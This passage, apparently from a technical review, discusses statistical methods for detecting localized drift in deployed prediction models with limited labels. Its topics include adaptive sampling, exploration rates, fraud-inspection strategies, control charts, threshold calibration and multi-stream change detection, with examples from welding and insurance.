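With eight inputs, the last-visit times also have almost no effect on the choice of cells. Even if every label fell in a different cell, 20 labels per step would reach only 4,000 of the 65,536 cells (6%) in 200 steps. PASS always accepts an unvisited cell, so it behaves almost exactly like uniform sampling over the input space. A label in one cell of a suspect region does little to steer exploration away from that region, because a region with 1% of the volume contains the equivalent of 655 cells.

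PASS takes about ten steps on average to get a first label in a drifted region that fills 1% of the input space, whether the space has two dimensions or eight. The full-pass time of 6,554 steps in eight dimensions matters for a region about the size of one cell, which has 0.0015% of the volume.

The simulated regions are boxes that take up the same fraction of every axis, so a region covering 1% of the input space spans more of each axis as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, it spans the square root of 0.01, or 10%, of each axis. With eight, it spans the eighth root, or 56%, and few engineers would call drift over such a region localized. The number of bins follows the suggestion of Pyeon and colleagues that a cell should be at most half as wide as the smallest region of interest. With eight inputs, four bins per axis are enough because each covers 25% of the axis, which is below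 the limit of 28%.

A box that covers 10% of each of the eight axes fills 0.1⁸ of the input space, or one part in a hundred million. With ten uniformly sampled labels per step, it would take ten million steps on average to get the first label inside the box, which is too long for any exploration rate to make up for.

But real faults usually depend on only some of the inputs. For example, a fault that occurs only when current and pressure are both in their top tenth covers 1% of the space whether the model has two inputs or eight, because the other six can take any value. The factory could build its grid on the two or three inputs most likely to determine where a fault occurs and let the others vary at random. Twenty bins on each of two inputs would bring the full pass back down to 40 steps. If the engineers pick the wrong inputs, they lose the benefit of recency but do no worse than uniform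 sampling, because the labels are still spread over the full range of the other inputs.

### Input space and traffic

PASS draws its candidate cells uniformly over the grid, regardless of how many cases arrive in each. The split strategy picks cases to label at random from the traffic. Both are forms of random exploration, but they can miss very different harms.

Suppose half of all welds follow one standard recipe, whose settings occupy 0.1% of the input space. A set of rarely used settings occupies 5% of the space and accounts for one weld in a thousand. With ten exploration labels per step, sampling uniformly over the input space takes an average of 100 steps to test a weld made to the standard recipe and 2.5 steps to test one made at the rare settings. Sampling from the traffic takes an average of one step for the standard recipe and 100 for the rare settings.

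A fault in the standard recipe spoils half the output, so a factory that covers only the input space can ship many bad welds before it finds the problem. Traffic coverage reveals the fault immediately, but it is a poor choice if the rare settings are for parts that hold a lift cable, where a single weak weld could kill someone. The decision depends on how serious each failure is as well as how many there are.

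The factory can split its exploration labels between the two kinds of sampling. With five labels from each, the average wait is about one step for the standard recipe and 4.3 steps for the rare settings. This roughly doubles the wait in a region that one method covers well, but it avoids the 100-step wait under the other method. Splitting the labels seems the sensible default unless there is a good reason to ignore either harm.

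Covering the input space is also difficult because many cells may never contain a case. The electricity study by Pyeon and colleagues has two inputs, the hour of the day and the share of power that comes from solar panels. A uniform grid over them includes midnight with a high solar share, which does not occur in Britain. Adding more inputs creates more of these impossible combinations. A factory that makes 5,000 welds a day can fill at most 7.6% of a grid with 65,536 cells in a day, and probably far less, because most welds have similar settings.

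When PASS draws an empty cell, a team that can label only real cases has to skip it. The proof of Proposition 2 then does not apply to that cell, because drawing and accepting it does not produce a label. For cells that fill only occasionally, the guarantee holds if cases keep arriving and the team gives each one a fixed minimum chance of selection. The team should also leave the last-visit time unchanged after a failed attempt, so that the cell keeps its priority until a case arrives.

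Clustering avoids the empty cells. *Clustering based active learning for evolving data streams* (Ienco, Bifet and colleagues, 2013) groups the cases in each new batch by similarity before choosing which ones to label, so that the labels cover all the data. In the paper's experiments on real datasets, this improved on other active learning methods. The paper uses the labels to train a classifier, but a monitor could explore the input space the same way, by labeling one case from each cluster in turn. Small clusters would then get more labels than their share of the traffic, and impossible settings would get none. A rare setting merged into a larger cluster would not get these extra labels.

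### Claims that nobody inspects

Coverage can fail altogether in insurance fraud detection. An insurer can establish fraud with high certainty only by investigating a claim, and it can afford to investigate only some of them. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) reports that insurers commonly investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those with the lowest. They then update the model with the results and use it to rank the next claims.

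A selection strategy is consistent if the model's estimates converge to the true values as investigations accumulate. Revelas and colleagues tested consistency in a simulation where each claim has two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. The probability of fraud is a logistic function of θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where the true values of θ₁ and θ₂ are both 1. The insurer starts with estimates of 2 and 1 and carries out 1,000 investigations, always choosing the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud.

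Because both estimates are positive, the top claim is always the one with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Its outcomes depend only on the sum of the weights, so the insurer learns that θ₁ + θ₂ is 2 but not how to divide that sum. The difference between the weights stays at its initial estimate of 1, so the final estimates are about 1.5 and 0.5. The predicted fraud probability is then 82% for a claim with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 62% for a claim with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The true probability for both is 73%. Investigating more claims with x₁ = x₂ = 1 would only make the insurer more certain of the sum.

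Revelas and colleagues propose instead drawing claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. High-risk claims are still the most likely to be selected, but every claim has a positive chance. In the same simulation, repeated 50 times, the estimates settled around the true weights. The evidence that the estimates are consistent is limited to these simulations and an unproven conjecture about sufficient conditions.

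The failure comes from too little variation in the data, not from the updating formula. They prove that the insurer can update the model exactly as if it had chosen the claims at random, provided that the choice depends only on past data. In this two-weight model, investigating two suitably different kinds of claim would provide enough variation, so the insurer doesn't strictly need to give every claim a positive chance of being investigated.

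The insurer needs the stronger condition when it cannot rely on one formula for all claims. If fraud in one group of claims is unrelated to fraud in the others, inspecting the other groups cannot reveal that group's fraud rate. Localized drift creates this situation, since the old formula may still be right everywhere except in the affected region. The chance of selection also has to stay above some minimum, because a group that had no fraud last year may have some now.

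In another simulation, Revelas and colleagues compared their strategy with Thompson sampling, dividing the range of a single claim characteristic into 50 groups. After 1,000 investigations, Thompson sampling had estimated the high fraud probabilities well but not the low ones, because it rarely chose claims from the low-probability groups. The proportional strategy estimated both well, because its formula uses results from risky claims to estimate the probabilities for safe ones. That advantage depends on the formula being correct, and a new kind of fraud in an apparently safe group would make the formula wrong.

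A positive chance of selection can also be too small to be useful. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day, investigates 100 of them, and has an average predicted fraud probability of 2%. A new fraud scheme produces five claims a day, each with a predicted probability of only 0.1%. If the insurer selects claims in proportion to predicted risk, each of these has a 0.05% chance of investigation, so the first investigation comes after about 400 days on average. If it selected all 100 claims uniformly at random, the average wait would be 20 days. Selecting 20 uniformly and the other 80 in proportion to risk would reduce the average wait from 400 days to about 85.

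Evidence from real card payments appears to favour the common practice. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) reports a study by Carcillo and colleagues in which choosing the transactions with the highest fraud probability gave the best learning. Fraud is so rare in such data that randomly chosen transactions are nearly all genuine, and labelling them teaches the model little about fraud. The highest-scoring real transactions are also varied, whereas the simulated insurer kept investigating the same kind of claim. The finding is a good reason to keep the random share modest. It is weaker evidence about new fraud that scores low, because labels from high-scoring transactions cannot show how much of it there is.

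Online shops have an additional problem because when their system blocks a suspicious payment, nobody finds out for certain whether it was fraudulent. Tax and colleagues at Booking.com describe the usual remedy as a control group, a fixed percentage of transactions that the system always approves. This gives the shop an unbiased sample of the traffic, but it has to let some fraud through. If the system would otherwise block 1,000 payments a day, a 1% control group lets ten of them through, and those ten are the shop's main evidence on whether the blocks are still justified.

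A shop can reduce this cost by approving suspicious transactions more often when the expected loss is small or the model's uncertainty is large. The sample then no longer represents the traffic directly, but the shop can correct for this with importance weights if it knows each transaction's probability of selection. Large payments still need some chance of approval, or the shop won't learn whether it is blocking them by mistake.

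### Opponents who adapt

Fraudsters can shift their attacks to regions that are no longer inspected, whereas electrode wear affects a welding machine whether or not the laboratory is testing it. Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters whose attempts fail tend to modify the attack until one succeeds, and then use the undetected version more often. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them. In fraud detection, drift therefore moves towards the least inspected regions, and a region that has been quiet for years can become active again.

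A predictable inspection order is easy to exploit. Suppose an insurer investigates the 100 highest-scoring claims each day, and a fraudster discovers by trial and error that claims for less than €900 never reach that group. He can then submit any number of false claims for €899 without being investigated. If the insurer also inspects each remaining claim with probability 1%, he can't predict which claims will be inspected, even if he knows the rule. The chance that 100 false claims all escape inspection is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and for 300 claims it is 5%.

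Random inspection at this rate is better at discovering fraud than at deterring it. A false claim that earns €899 with probability 99% remains profitable unless the penalty for being caught is about 99 times that amount. But the first discovery gives the insurer a labelled example, which it can exploit by investigating similar claims. The insurer should then expect the fraudster to switch to a different kind of claim, so it has to keep exploring.

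The distribution of exploration labels should also be judged differently when there is an opponent. If a natural fault is equally likely to occur anywhere, a policy can neglect a few small regions, because the fault will probably be somewhere else. But an opponent who knows the inspection probabilities will choose the region that is least likely to be inspected. If fraud is equally damaging and equally easy in every region, the best defence is to inspect all regions with equal probability. If some regions offer larger gains, they need more inspection.

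Under the last-visit rule in PASS, a region that has just received a label is unlikely to receive another soon. In the example with 400 cells and ten exploration labels per step, the chance that exploration returns to a cell within ten steps of a visit is about 5%, against 22% under uniform sampling. This gap is not open to exploitation when drift comes from a physical cause such as electrode wear, but a fraudster who learns of an investigation can take advantage of it. If opponents can observe inspections, the team should choose at least some of its exploration labels without regard to earlier visits.

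## From unevenly chosen labels to an alarm

At the end of each step the monitor has M new residuals, some from suspect regions and the rest from wherever exploration went. It needs a summary that rises when only a few of them come from a drifted region. The plain average is too weak for this. Pyeon and colleagues use two other summaries, the mean of the largest absolute residuals and the logarithm of the residual variance. Each goes into a one-sided version of the EWMA:

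zₜ = λ max(0, θₜ − θ₀) + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, starting from z₀ = 0.

Here θₜ is the summary for step t, θ₀ is its normal mean, and λ is 0.2 in their simulations.

A batch below the normal mean counts as zero, so it cannot cancel earlier evidence. If three successive batches deviate from θ₀ by +2, −2 and +2, this chart reaches 0.66, while an ordinary EWMA reaches 0.34. This difference matters when a policy samples the drifted region in some steps but not others. One drawback is that the statistic never settles at zero. For a normally distributed summary, it stays around 0.4 standard deviations even when nothing has changed, so the usual threshold formulas for an EWMA do not apply.

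### The largest residuals

The top-r statistic is the mean of the r largest absolute residuals among the M labels of a step. In a batch of 20 clean labels with normal noise, the largest absolute residual averages about 2.2σ and the ten largest average about 1.25σ, so θ₀ is well above zero.

The best r depends on how many labels the drift affects. Suppose one of the 20 labels comes from a region with Δ = 3. The statistic rises by about two of its normal standard deviations with r = 1, but by only about one with r = 10, because nine ordinary residuals dilute the signal. If instead ten labels come from a region with Δ = 1, the rise is about one standard deviation with r = 1 and 1.4 with r = 10. A very small r also makes the chart react to every mistyped laboratory result.

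Pyeon and colleagues recommend setting r near the number of affected labels expected in a batch, starting low and adjusting after a short pilot. In PASS, that number depends on the exploration rate. With M = 20 and ε = 0.5, a batch has ten exploitation labels, and if about half of them stay inside the region, r = 5 is reasonable. It will be too high just after a change, when perhaps one label in the batch has drifted.

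The choice of r matters less for TSSRP, the stream-ranking algorithm of Zhang and Mei, which raises an alarm when the sum of the r largest Shiryaev-Roberts statistics reaches a threshold A. These statistics grow exponentially with the evidence, so the largest dominates the sum. If the natural logarithms of the top three are 11, 8 and 7, the largest statistic makes up 94% of their sum. Zhang and Mei suggest setting r to the number of streams observed per step when nobody knows how many will change.

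### Why the variance chart needs contrast

Pyeon and colleagues' second summary is ln s², where s² is the sample variance of the step's residuals. The distribution of ln s² is closer to normal than that of s². For 20 normal residuals with σ = 1, ln s² has a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.33.

Suppose that a fraction q of the labels falls in the drifted region, and measure residuals in units of σ. Residuals inside the region have mean Δ and those outside have mean 0, while both groups have variance 1. The overall variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their means:

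Var(e) = 1 + q(1 − q)Δ².

The table gives the result for Δ = 3 and the mean squared residual, 1 + qΔ², which measures spread around zero instead of around the batch's mean.

| Share of labels in the region (q) | Residual variance | Rise in its logarithm, in normal standard deviations of ln s² | Mean squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.3 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
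| 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Uniform sampling gives q = 0.01 for a 1% region, which leaves the variance chart with almost no signal. The figure of 1.09 is also an average over very different batches. Most contain no drifted label and have an expected variance of 1, while a batch with exactly one has an expected variance of 1.45.

The signal peaks when half the labels are inside the region, then falls, and disappears when all of them are inside. A batch drawn entirely from the drifted region has residuals around 3 with ordinary scatter, and the variance measures only the scatter. Exploration labels therefore have a second use, because they supply the contrast that makes the drifted residuals stand out. If every exploitation label landed in the region, ε = 0.5 would give nearly the maximum variance, ε = 0.2 would give about 2.4, and at ε = 0 the chart could not detect the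 drift.

PASS is unlikely to concentrate its labels that far, because many of its follow-up points fall outside the region. A stream policy such as TRAS can, because it may keep all its observations on the streams that have changed. Global drift goes undetected in the same way under any policy if it shifts all outcomes by the same amount. The simplest remedy is to chart the mean squared residual, which keeps rising with q. Top-r also works at q = 1.

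### The score vector

Both summaries rely on the size of the errors, and some drifts leave that unchanged. Suppose that machine A starts to make fewer weak welds than the classifier expects and machine B makes more, in such a way that the overall error rate stays the same. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, propose a statistic that can detect such a change. The score of an observation is the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which indicates how the parameters would have to move to make that observation more probable. For linear regression with normal noise, it is

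s = (y − xᵀθ)x/σ²,

the residual multiplied by the inputs. If the model is correct, the score has a mean of zero. If the true parameters move by a small amount, its mean moves away from zero.

The monitor averages the score vectors with an EWMA and measures how far the average z is from its normal value s̄ with Hotelling's statistic, T² = (z − s̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − s̄), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores. The alarm threshold is a high quantile of T² on stable data held out from the model fit. Zhang, Bui and Apley estimate Σ from the training data alone, because using the same data for Σ and the threshold would make the threshold too low. After an alarm, multiplying the scores by the inverse Fisher information matrix helps identify which parameters have changed.

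Their main example has far more labels than the factory. It covers 196,587 credit card customers and uses λ = 0.001, which gives an effective memory of about 1,000 customers, or roughly a week. At 20 labels per step, the same memory would span 50 steps.

The method is also poorly suited to localized drift, because a shift in 1% of the input space is not a change in a few global parameters. Under even sampling, such a shift moves the intercept's component of the average score by only 1% of what a global shift would. Adaptive sampling raises that share, but it also disturbs the chart in two ways when nothing has drifted.

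First, aimed labels change the distribution of the inputs. Zhang, Bui and Apley point out that such a change can raise T² by itself, because it alters the covariance of the scores. In a model with one input, scaled so that x² averages 1, a policy that sends half its labels to x = 2 raises the average of x² among the labels to 2.5. The variance of the score rises by the same factor, so T² averages about 2.5 times its normal value. They recommend also charting each transformed component separately, which is more robust, but in this example the component would still fall outside limits of three standard deviations 5.8% of the time instead of 0.27%.

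Second, the functional form of most models is slightly wrong. Maximum likelihood fitting still makes the scores average to zero over the training data, because inputs where the model predicts too high offset inputs where it predicts too low. If a policy labels mainly one kind of input, these errors no longer cancel, and the mean score shifts even without drift.

### Setting the threshold for the policy in use

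Residual charts have a related problem. Exploitation favours noisy and badly fitted regions, so the residuals it collects are larger than average even when nothing has changed, which can raise the false alarm rate. This would not happen if the noise and the model's fit were the same everywhere, because new residuals near old large ones would be no more extreme than any others, but real processes are rarely so uniform.

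The thick-sheet welds from earlier show how strong this effect can be. They have three times the ordinary noise, so PASS gives them nine times the usual weight. Suppose 47% of follow-up points stay among these welds, as they do for a well-placed anchor in two dimensions. At ε = 0.5, each label there then leads to about 0.5 × 9 × 0.47 = 2.1 more while such labels are still rare, so the cluster grows by itself. Growth stops when thick sheet accounts for about 15% of the stored labels.

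To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose the monitor uses r = 1 without an EWMA and raises an alarm when any of the step's 20 absolute residuals exceeds b. The table shows the long-run result for four exploration rates, with b in units of ordinary noise.

| Exploration rate (ε) | Share of labels on thick sheet | ARL0 if b stays at 6.7 | b needed for an ARL0 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 200 | 6.7 |
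| 0.8 | 2.6% | 76 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 14 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 7 | 10.0 |

A team that sets its threshold under uniform sampling and then lowers ε to 0.5 gets a false alarm every 14 steps instead of every 200. Recalibrating the threshold returns the false alarm rate to normal but delays detection. A drift of six standard deviations in ordinary sheet puts 24% of the affected residuals above the original threshold of 6.7, but only 0.03% above the recalibrated threshold of 9.4. Less exploration sends more labels to the drifted region once the policy has found it, but each residual there must now exceed the higher threshold to raise an alarm. Averaging over more residuals and more steps would shrink these differences but not reverse them.

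Standardizing the residuals removes the cause of the problem. In this example, b is then 3.7 for every exploration rate, and a quarter of the labels from an ordinary region with Δ = 3 exceed it. With raw residuals and b = 6.7, only one in 10,000 of these labels exceeds b.

Pyeon and colleagues add noise with the same standard deviation everywhere in their simulations, so they do not test this case. Misfit may still affect their results. One of their test functions ranges over about 30 units, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. If the fitted model were off by 1% of that range, the error would be about six times the noise's standard deviation.

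PASS has no theory of false alarms yet, so its threshold has to be set by simulation, and the simulation must include the policy. The team starts with the labels it already has and outcomes from a stable period. In each run, it lets the policy choose what to label, computes the residuals, and updates the weights and the chart, repeating these steps until an alarm. After many runs, it adjusts the threshold b, usually by bisection, until the average run has the intended length. The standard deviation of run length is about equal to its mean, so with an ARL0 of 200, 1,000 runs give a standard error of about six steps, and 100 runs give 20.

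Two shortcuts can make the simulated threshold too low. The first is to shuffle the residuals over the whole input space before simulating. This spreads the thick-sheet noise evenly, so the policy has no noisy region to concentrate on, and the simulation gives b = 6.7, which in use produces a false alarm every 14 steps. The second is to simulate too short a period. At ε = 0.5, thick sheet reaches 6% of the stored labels only when the store has grown about sevenfold, and 12% after it has grown nearly a hundredfold, so a threshold that suits the first 200 steps may be too low two years later.

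In their electricity study, Pyeon and colleagues ran 1,000 bootstrap simulations on data from 2020, using the same sampling strategy as in live monitoring, and set b at the 99.5% quantile of the resulting statistics. This approach is right in principle, but a 0.5% chance per step does not translate exactly into an ARL0 of 200, because successive EWMA values are computed from overlapping data and those above the threshold come in clusters. If each simulation contributed one value, only five values lay above the threshold, so the true chance per step could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%.

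Very small problems don't require simulation. *Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses* (Yi and Yang, 2025) studies two production lines with pass-or-fail outcomes. The sampling policy favours the line with more evidence of a change but selects each line with at least a fixed minimum probability. The system's state consists only of the number of units sampled from each line and the number of positive outcomes on each, so a computer can list every state after n units and add up the probabilities of all the paths to it, including the policy's choices. These probabilities determine limits that a line exceeds with a probability of at most 0.27% when nothing has changed.

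With limits set this way, Yi and Yang found that adaptive sampling detected changes with higher probability than equal randomization at sample sizes of 20 or more. The false alarm rate applies to a sample of fixed size, so a team that checks after every unit would need a stricter limit. Twenty units on two lines give fewer than 2,000 states, but a continuous input space with hundreds of stored residuals is far too large for this method to handle.

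### Many regions, two charts

Dividing the input space into regions and charting each one avoids diluting a local change, but every added chart can also raise false alarms. If 100 independent charts each have an ARL0 of 200, one of them gives a false alarm about every two steps. Restoring a joint ARL0 of 200 requires an ARL0 of about 20,000 for each chart. For the one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5, Siegmund's approximation then gives a threshold of about 8.0 instead of 3.5, and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from 7.4 observations to 16.4. These figures apply when every chart receives an observation at every step. With a small label budget, detection takes longer because each region has to wait for its next label.

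Zhang and Mei prove that TSSRP's ARL0 is at least A/K under its own adaptive sampling. Before a change, the sum of the K Shiryaev-Roberts statistics has expected value Kt at step t, whichever streams the policy has observed. The sum must be at least A when the alarm is raised, so the expected time to a false alarm is at least A/K steps.

With 100 streams and a required ARL0 of 1,000, A = 100,000 is therefore always sufficient. Because this value is conservative, Zhang and Mei use it only as the upper end of the search when they find A by simulation. On a logarithmic scale, the factor of K adds ln K to the evidence required, which is 4.6 for 100 streams. One reading from a stream with a shift of 1.5 standard deviations adds 1.125 on average, so the extra evidence takes about four more readings. Doubling the number of streams again adds less than one reading. The guarantee depends on knowing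 the distribution of normal readings, because a stream that is noisier than the formula assumes will inflate its own statistic.

Running the top-r and variance charts side by side is a milder case. If they were independent, two charts with an ARL0 of 200 would have a joint ARL0 of about 100. They use the same residuals and tend to rise together, so their joint ARL0 is between 100 and 200, and Pyeon and colleagues advise calibrating the two thresholds jointly. Even if the charts were independent, raising each ARL0 to 400 would restore a joint ARL0 of about 200 and lengthen the CUSUM delay above only from 7.4 to 8.7 observations. In Pyeon and colleagues' simulations, the two charts react almost equally fast to localized drift, so the main reason to run both is to catch changes that one of them cannot detect, such as a global shift, which the variance chart misses.

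### Bounding the chance of ever raising a false alarm

A chart with a finite ARL0 will eventually raise a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step, an ARL0 of 200 means a 63% chance of at least one within 200 steps, or 84% within a year for a factory that checks daily. That is tolerable if an alarm leads an engineer to inspect a few welds, but less so if it takes the model out of service. A different kind of test keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen value δ.

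*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) develops such a test for settings with few labels. It tracks the running risk, which is the model's expected loss averaged over all steps since monitoring began, with losses between 0 and 1. The test raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the running risk exceeds an upper bound on the risk before deployment by more than a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all steps simultaneously with probability 1 − δ_T, and the upper bound holds with probability 1 − δ_S. A false alarm requires at least one bound to fail, so the probability of a false alarm over the entire run is at most δ_T + δ_S.

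This much comes from an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses labelled cases only. Zhang, Cai and colleagues add unlabelled cases, for which a second model supplies synthetic labels. The estimate of the risk at each step is

η × (mean synthetic loss on unlabelled cases) + (mean true loss on labelled cases) − η × (mean synthetic loss on labelled cases).

The two synthetic terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased however bad the synthetic labels are. Good synthetic labels reduce the estimate's variance, because the last term then removes much of the random variation caused by which cases received true labels. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels, and the method sets it from the previous 60 steps.

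With the extra data, the estimate can fall anywhere from −η to 1 + η, and the confidence bound has to allow for this wider range. Zhang, Cai and colleagues show that their method gives an earlier alarm only if the reduction in variance outweighs the effect of the wider range.

In the experiments, each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, and δ was 0.25. In the first test, the images given to a classifier gradually became noisier, and the running risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labelled-only method at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In the second test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and the running risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labelled-only method at about step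 530. Better synthetic labels led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest. Among runs without a harmful shift, the share with a false alarm stayed below the target throughout.

The delay after the limit was crossed fell by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, which is a moderate gain. A 25% chance of a false alarm is also high for a test whose main appeal is strict control of false alarms.

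The running average causes a larger problem in long deployments. Suppose the risk stays at its original level for n steps and then rises by 0.2, with a tolerance of 0.05. The running risk passes the limit only after another n/3 steps, which is 334 steps after 1,000 quiet ones and more than 3,300 after 10,000. Only then can the test start to accumulate the evidence it needs. An ARL0 chart avoids this delay because it gives old data little or no weight, but it accepts occasional false alarms in exchange.

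The test is also not designed to detect localized drift. If the loss rises by 0.5 in a region with 1% of the traffic, the average loss rises by only 0.005, and a test of the average is correct not to raise an alarm. A team could run one test per region and divide δ among them. With 100 regions, this would roughly double the statistical margin in a standard bound even if each region had as many labels as the single test, and each would have far fewer.

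The guarantee does not hold as stated when labels are chosen adaptively. It allows only η to depend on earlier results and requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the current traffic. Suppose thick sheet makes up 10% of the traffic and has an expected loss of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for everything else, so the true risk is 0.13. If a policy takes half its labels from thick sheet, the labelled-only estimate averages 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.05, this eventually triggers an alarm even though nothing has changed.

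Synthetic labels reduce the bias but don't remove it. If the second model estimates the loss on thick sheet as 0.3 and is correct elsewhere, the estimate with η = 1 averages 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. The synthetic terms no longer cancel because the labelled and unlabelled cases come from different mixtures.

The team can restore the guarantee by weighting each labelled case by its frequency in the traffic divided by its frequency under the policy. This makes the expected value at each step, given the past, correct again. The confidence bound also needs a limit on the weights, which exploration provides. If a share ε of the labels is drawn at random from the traffic, no weight exceeds 1/ε, so the limit is 2 at ε = 0.5 and 5 at ε = 0.2. Without exploration there is no limit. A simpler solution is to run the test on the exploration labels alone and leave the exploitation labels to a residual chart,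 with δ covering only the test's alarms. PASS would first have to draw those exploration labels from the traffic.

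## How a fixed exploration rate affects detection delay

Change-detection theory covers the choice of ε in a simpler setting than a continuous input space. One of K streams changes at an unknown time, and the monitor can observe only some of the streams at each step. The aim is still the shortest detection delay for a required ARL0. In the factory, the streams could be ten welding machines, with enough laboratory time to test one weld per step.

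### The shortest possible delay

With a single stream, the monitor only has to decide when to raise the alarm. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the classic lower bound on the delay for a large ARL0:

detection delay ≥ ln(ARL0)/D, approximately.

The numerator is roughly the amount of evidence an alarm requires. From any starting point, data from an unchanged stream reach a likelihood ratio of 200 with probability at most 1 in 200. A monitor with an ARL0 of 200 therefore raises an alarm only once the logarithm of the ratio reaches about ln 200, or 5.3.

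The denominator D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount that one observation adds to this logarithm after the change. As with TRAS, it equals Δ²/2 for normal data and a shift of Δ standard deviations. At an ARL0 of 200, the bound is 10.6 observations for a shift of one standard deviation (D = 0.5) and 1.2 for a shift of three (D = 4.5).

The formula accurately predicts how the delay grows with ARL0, but not the delay itself. At an ARL0 of 200, the one-sided CUSUM described earlier detects a shift of one standard deviation in 7.4 observations, while the formula gives 10.6. The difference stays near 3.4 observations as ARL0 increases, so it becomes a smaller share of the delay. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen with a shift of half a standard deviation, the delay grew by 1/D, or eight steps, for each unit of ln(ARL0). Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about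 18 steps to the delay.

*Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) extends the bound to a monitor that chooses what to observe. The bound has the same form, but D is now the largest divergence among the available observations. No policy can gather evidence faster than an oracle that knows which stream will change and always observes it.

This bound does not depend on the number of streams, and Veeravalli and colleagues prove that a procedure without the oracle's knowledge can reach it as ARL0 grows. The evidence needed for an alarm grows without limit as ARL0 increases, but the time needed to find the right stream stays bounded, so the search becomes a negligible part of the delay. The search may not be negligible at an ARL0 of 200.

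### An ε-greedy detector

Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, analyse a method with a constant exploration rate, the ε-greedy change detector. It starts with a finite list of possible changes, such as "machine 4 has shifted by one standard deviation", and keeps two CUSUM statistics for each, one for exploration data and one for exploitation data. At every step it does the following:

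1. It raises an alarm if any exploitation CUSUM has reached the threshold.
2. Otherwise, it explores with probability ε. It observes a randomly chosen stream and updates the exploration CUSUMs.
3. With probability 1 − ε it exploits. It finds the possible change with the largest exploration CUSUM, makes the observation that would be most informative if that change had occurred, and updates the exploitation CUSUMs.

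Gopalan and colleagues compare the exploration CUSUMs to queues that grow as evidence arrives and can't fall below zero. After a change, the queue for the true change grows fastest on average. Once it is the longest, the algorithm observes the right stream in nearly every exploitation step.

The bound on the expected delay has two parts. The first part, which covers the time to confirm the change, is 8 ln β/((1 − ε)D), where ε is the exploration rate and ln β is the alarm threshold. The second part covers the time to identify the changed stream and grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ when ε is small. Raising the exploration rate therefore increases the first part and reduces the second.

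The bound is much too loose for choosing ε. For K streams and a shift of Δ, its second part is of order K⁵/(ε⁴Δ⁸). With ten streams, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.2, that is 62.5 million steps before any constant factor. In a simulation with ten locations, the method took about 112 steps. Gopalan and colleagues say they did not try to tighten this part of the bound.

The first part is loose as well. Their lower bound for any method is ln(1/α)/(20D), where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm before a fixed step m. Veeravalli and colleagues note that the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 160. They also object to the false alarm condition because it restricts only the first m steps. A detector that always raises an alarm just after step m would meet the condition and have zero delay for every later change, because it would already have stopped.

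In simulations, Gopalan and colleagues placed N locations along a line and shifted the mean at one of them at step 40. Each method could observe one location per step, and the exploration rate ε was 0.2. The table shows the average delay over 5,000 runs. The original table labels these numbers as stopping times, but that would mean the oracle stopped at step 30, before the change.

| Locations | Oracle | ε-greedy | ε-greedy using all data to locate the change | Uniform random sampling |
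|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 112 | 98 | 306 |
| 15 | 31 | 158 | 129 | 460 |
| 20 | 31 | 196 | 163 | 616 |
| 25 | 31 | 253 | 191 | 764 |

With N locations, uniform sampling takes about N times as long to detect a change as an oracle that always samples the changed location, because only one observation in N comes from that location. The ε-greedy detector cuts that delay by about two thirds, but its delay varies widely. With 25 locations, the standard deviation was 216 steps, nearly as large as the mean.

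All methods used the threshold that Gopalan and colleagues had set for the oracle, so the methods' ARL0s may differ, which weakens the comparison. No method raised a false alarm in any run, but with only 40 steps before the change, there was little opportunity for one.

The results also give a rough split of the delay between searching and confirming. With 25 locations, an oracle that could use only 80% of the steps would need about 39 steps, which leaves 214 of the 253 steps for the search. At ε = 0.2, exploration visits each location every 125 steps on average, so the search took about 1.7 visits per location. If 1.7 visits were also enough at ε = 0.5, the search would take 86 steps and the confirmation 62, for a total of about 150, which suggests that an exploration rate of 0.2 is too low for this problem.

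Gopalan and colleagues ran a second experiment on recordings from four industrial machines, one of which developed a fault. They fitted normal distributions to an audio model's errors on healthy and faulty machines, and each method could sample only one machine at a time. With only four machines to search, the ε-greedy detector's delays were close to the oracle's, while uniform sampling was slower and much more variable.

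Veeravalli and colleagues also argue that the delay can grow with the length of the quiet period before the change, because old data can bias the estimate of which stream has changed. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) repeat this criticism in *Learning Where to Look*. But Gopalan and colleagues found a roughly constant average delay when they varied the time of the change.

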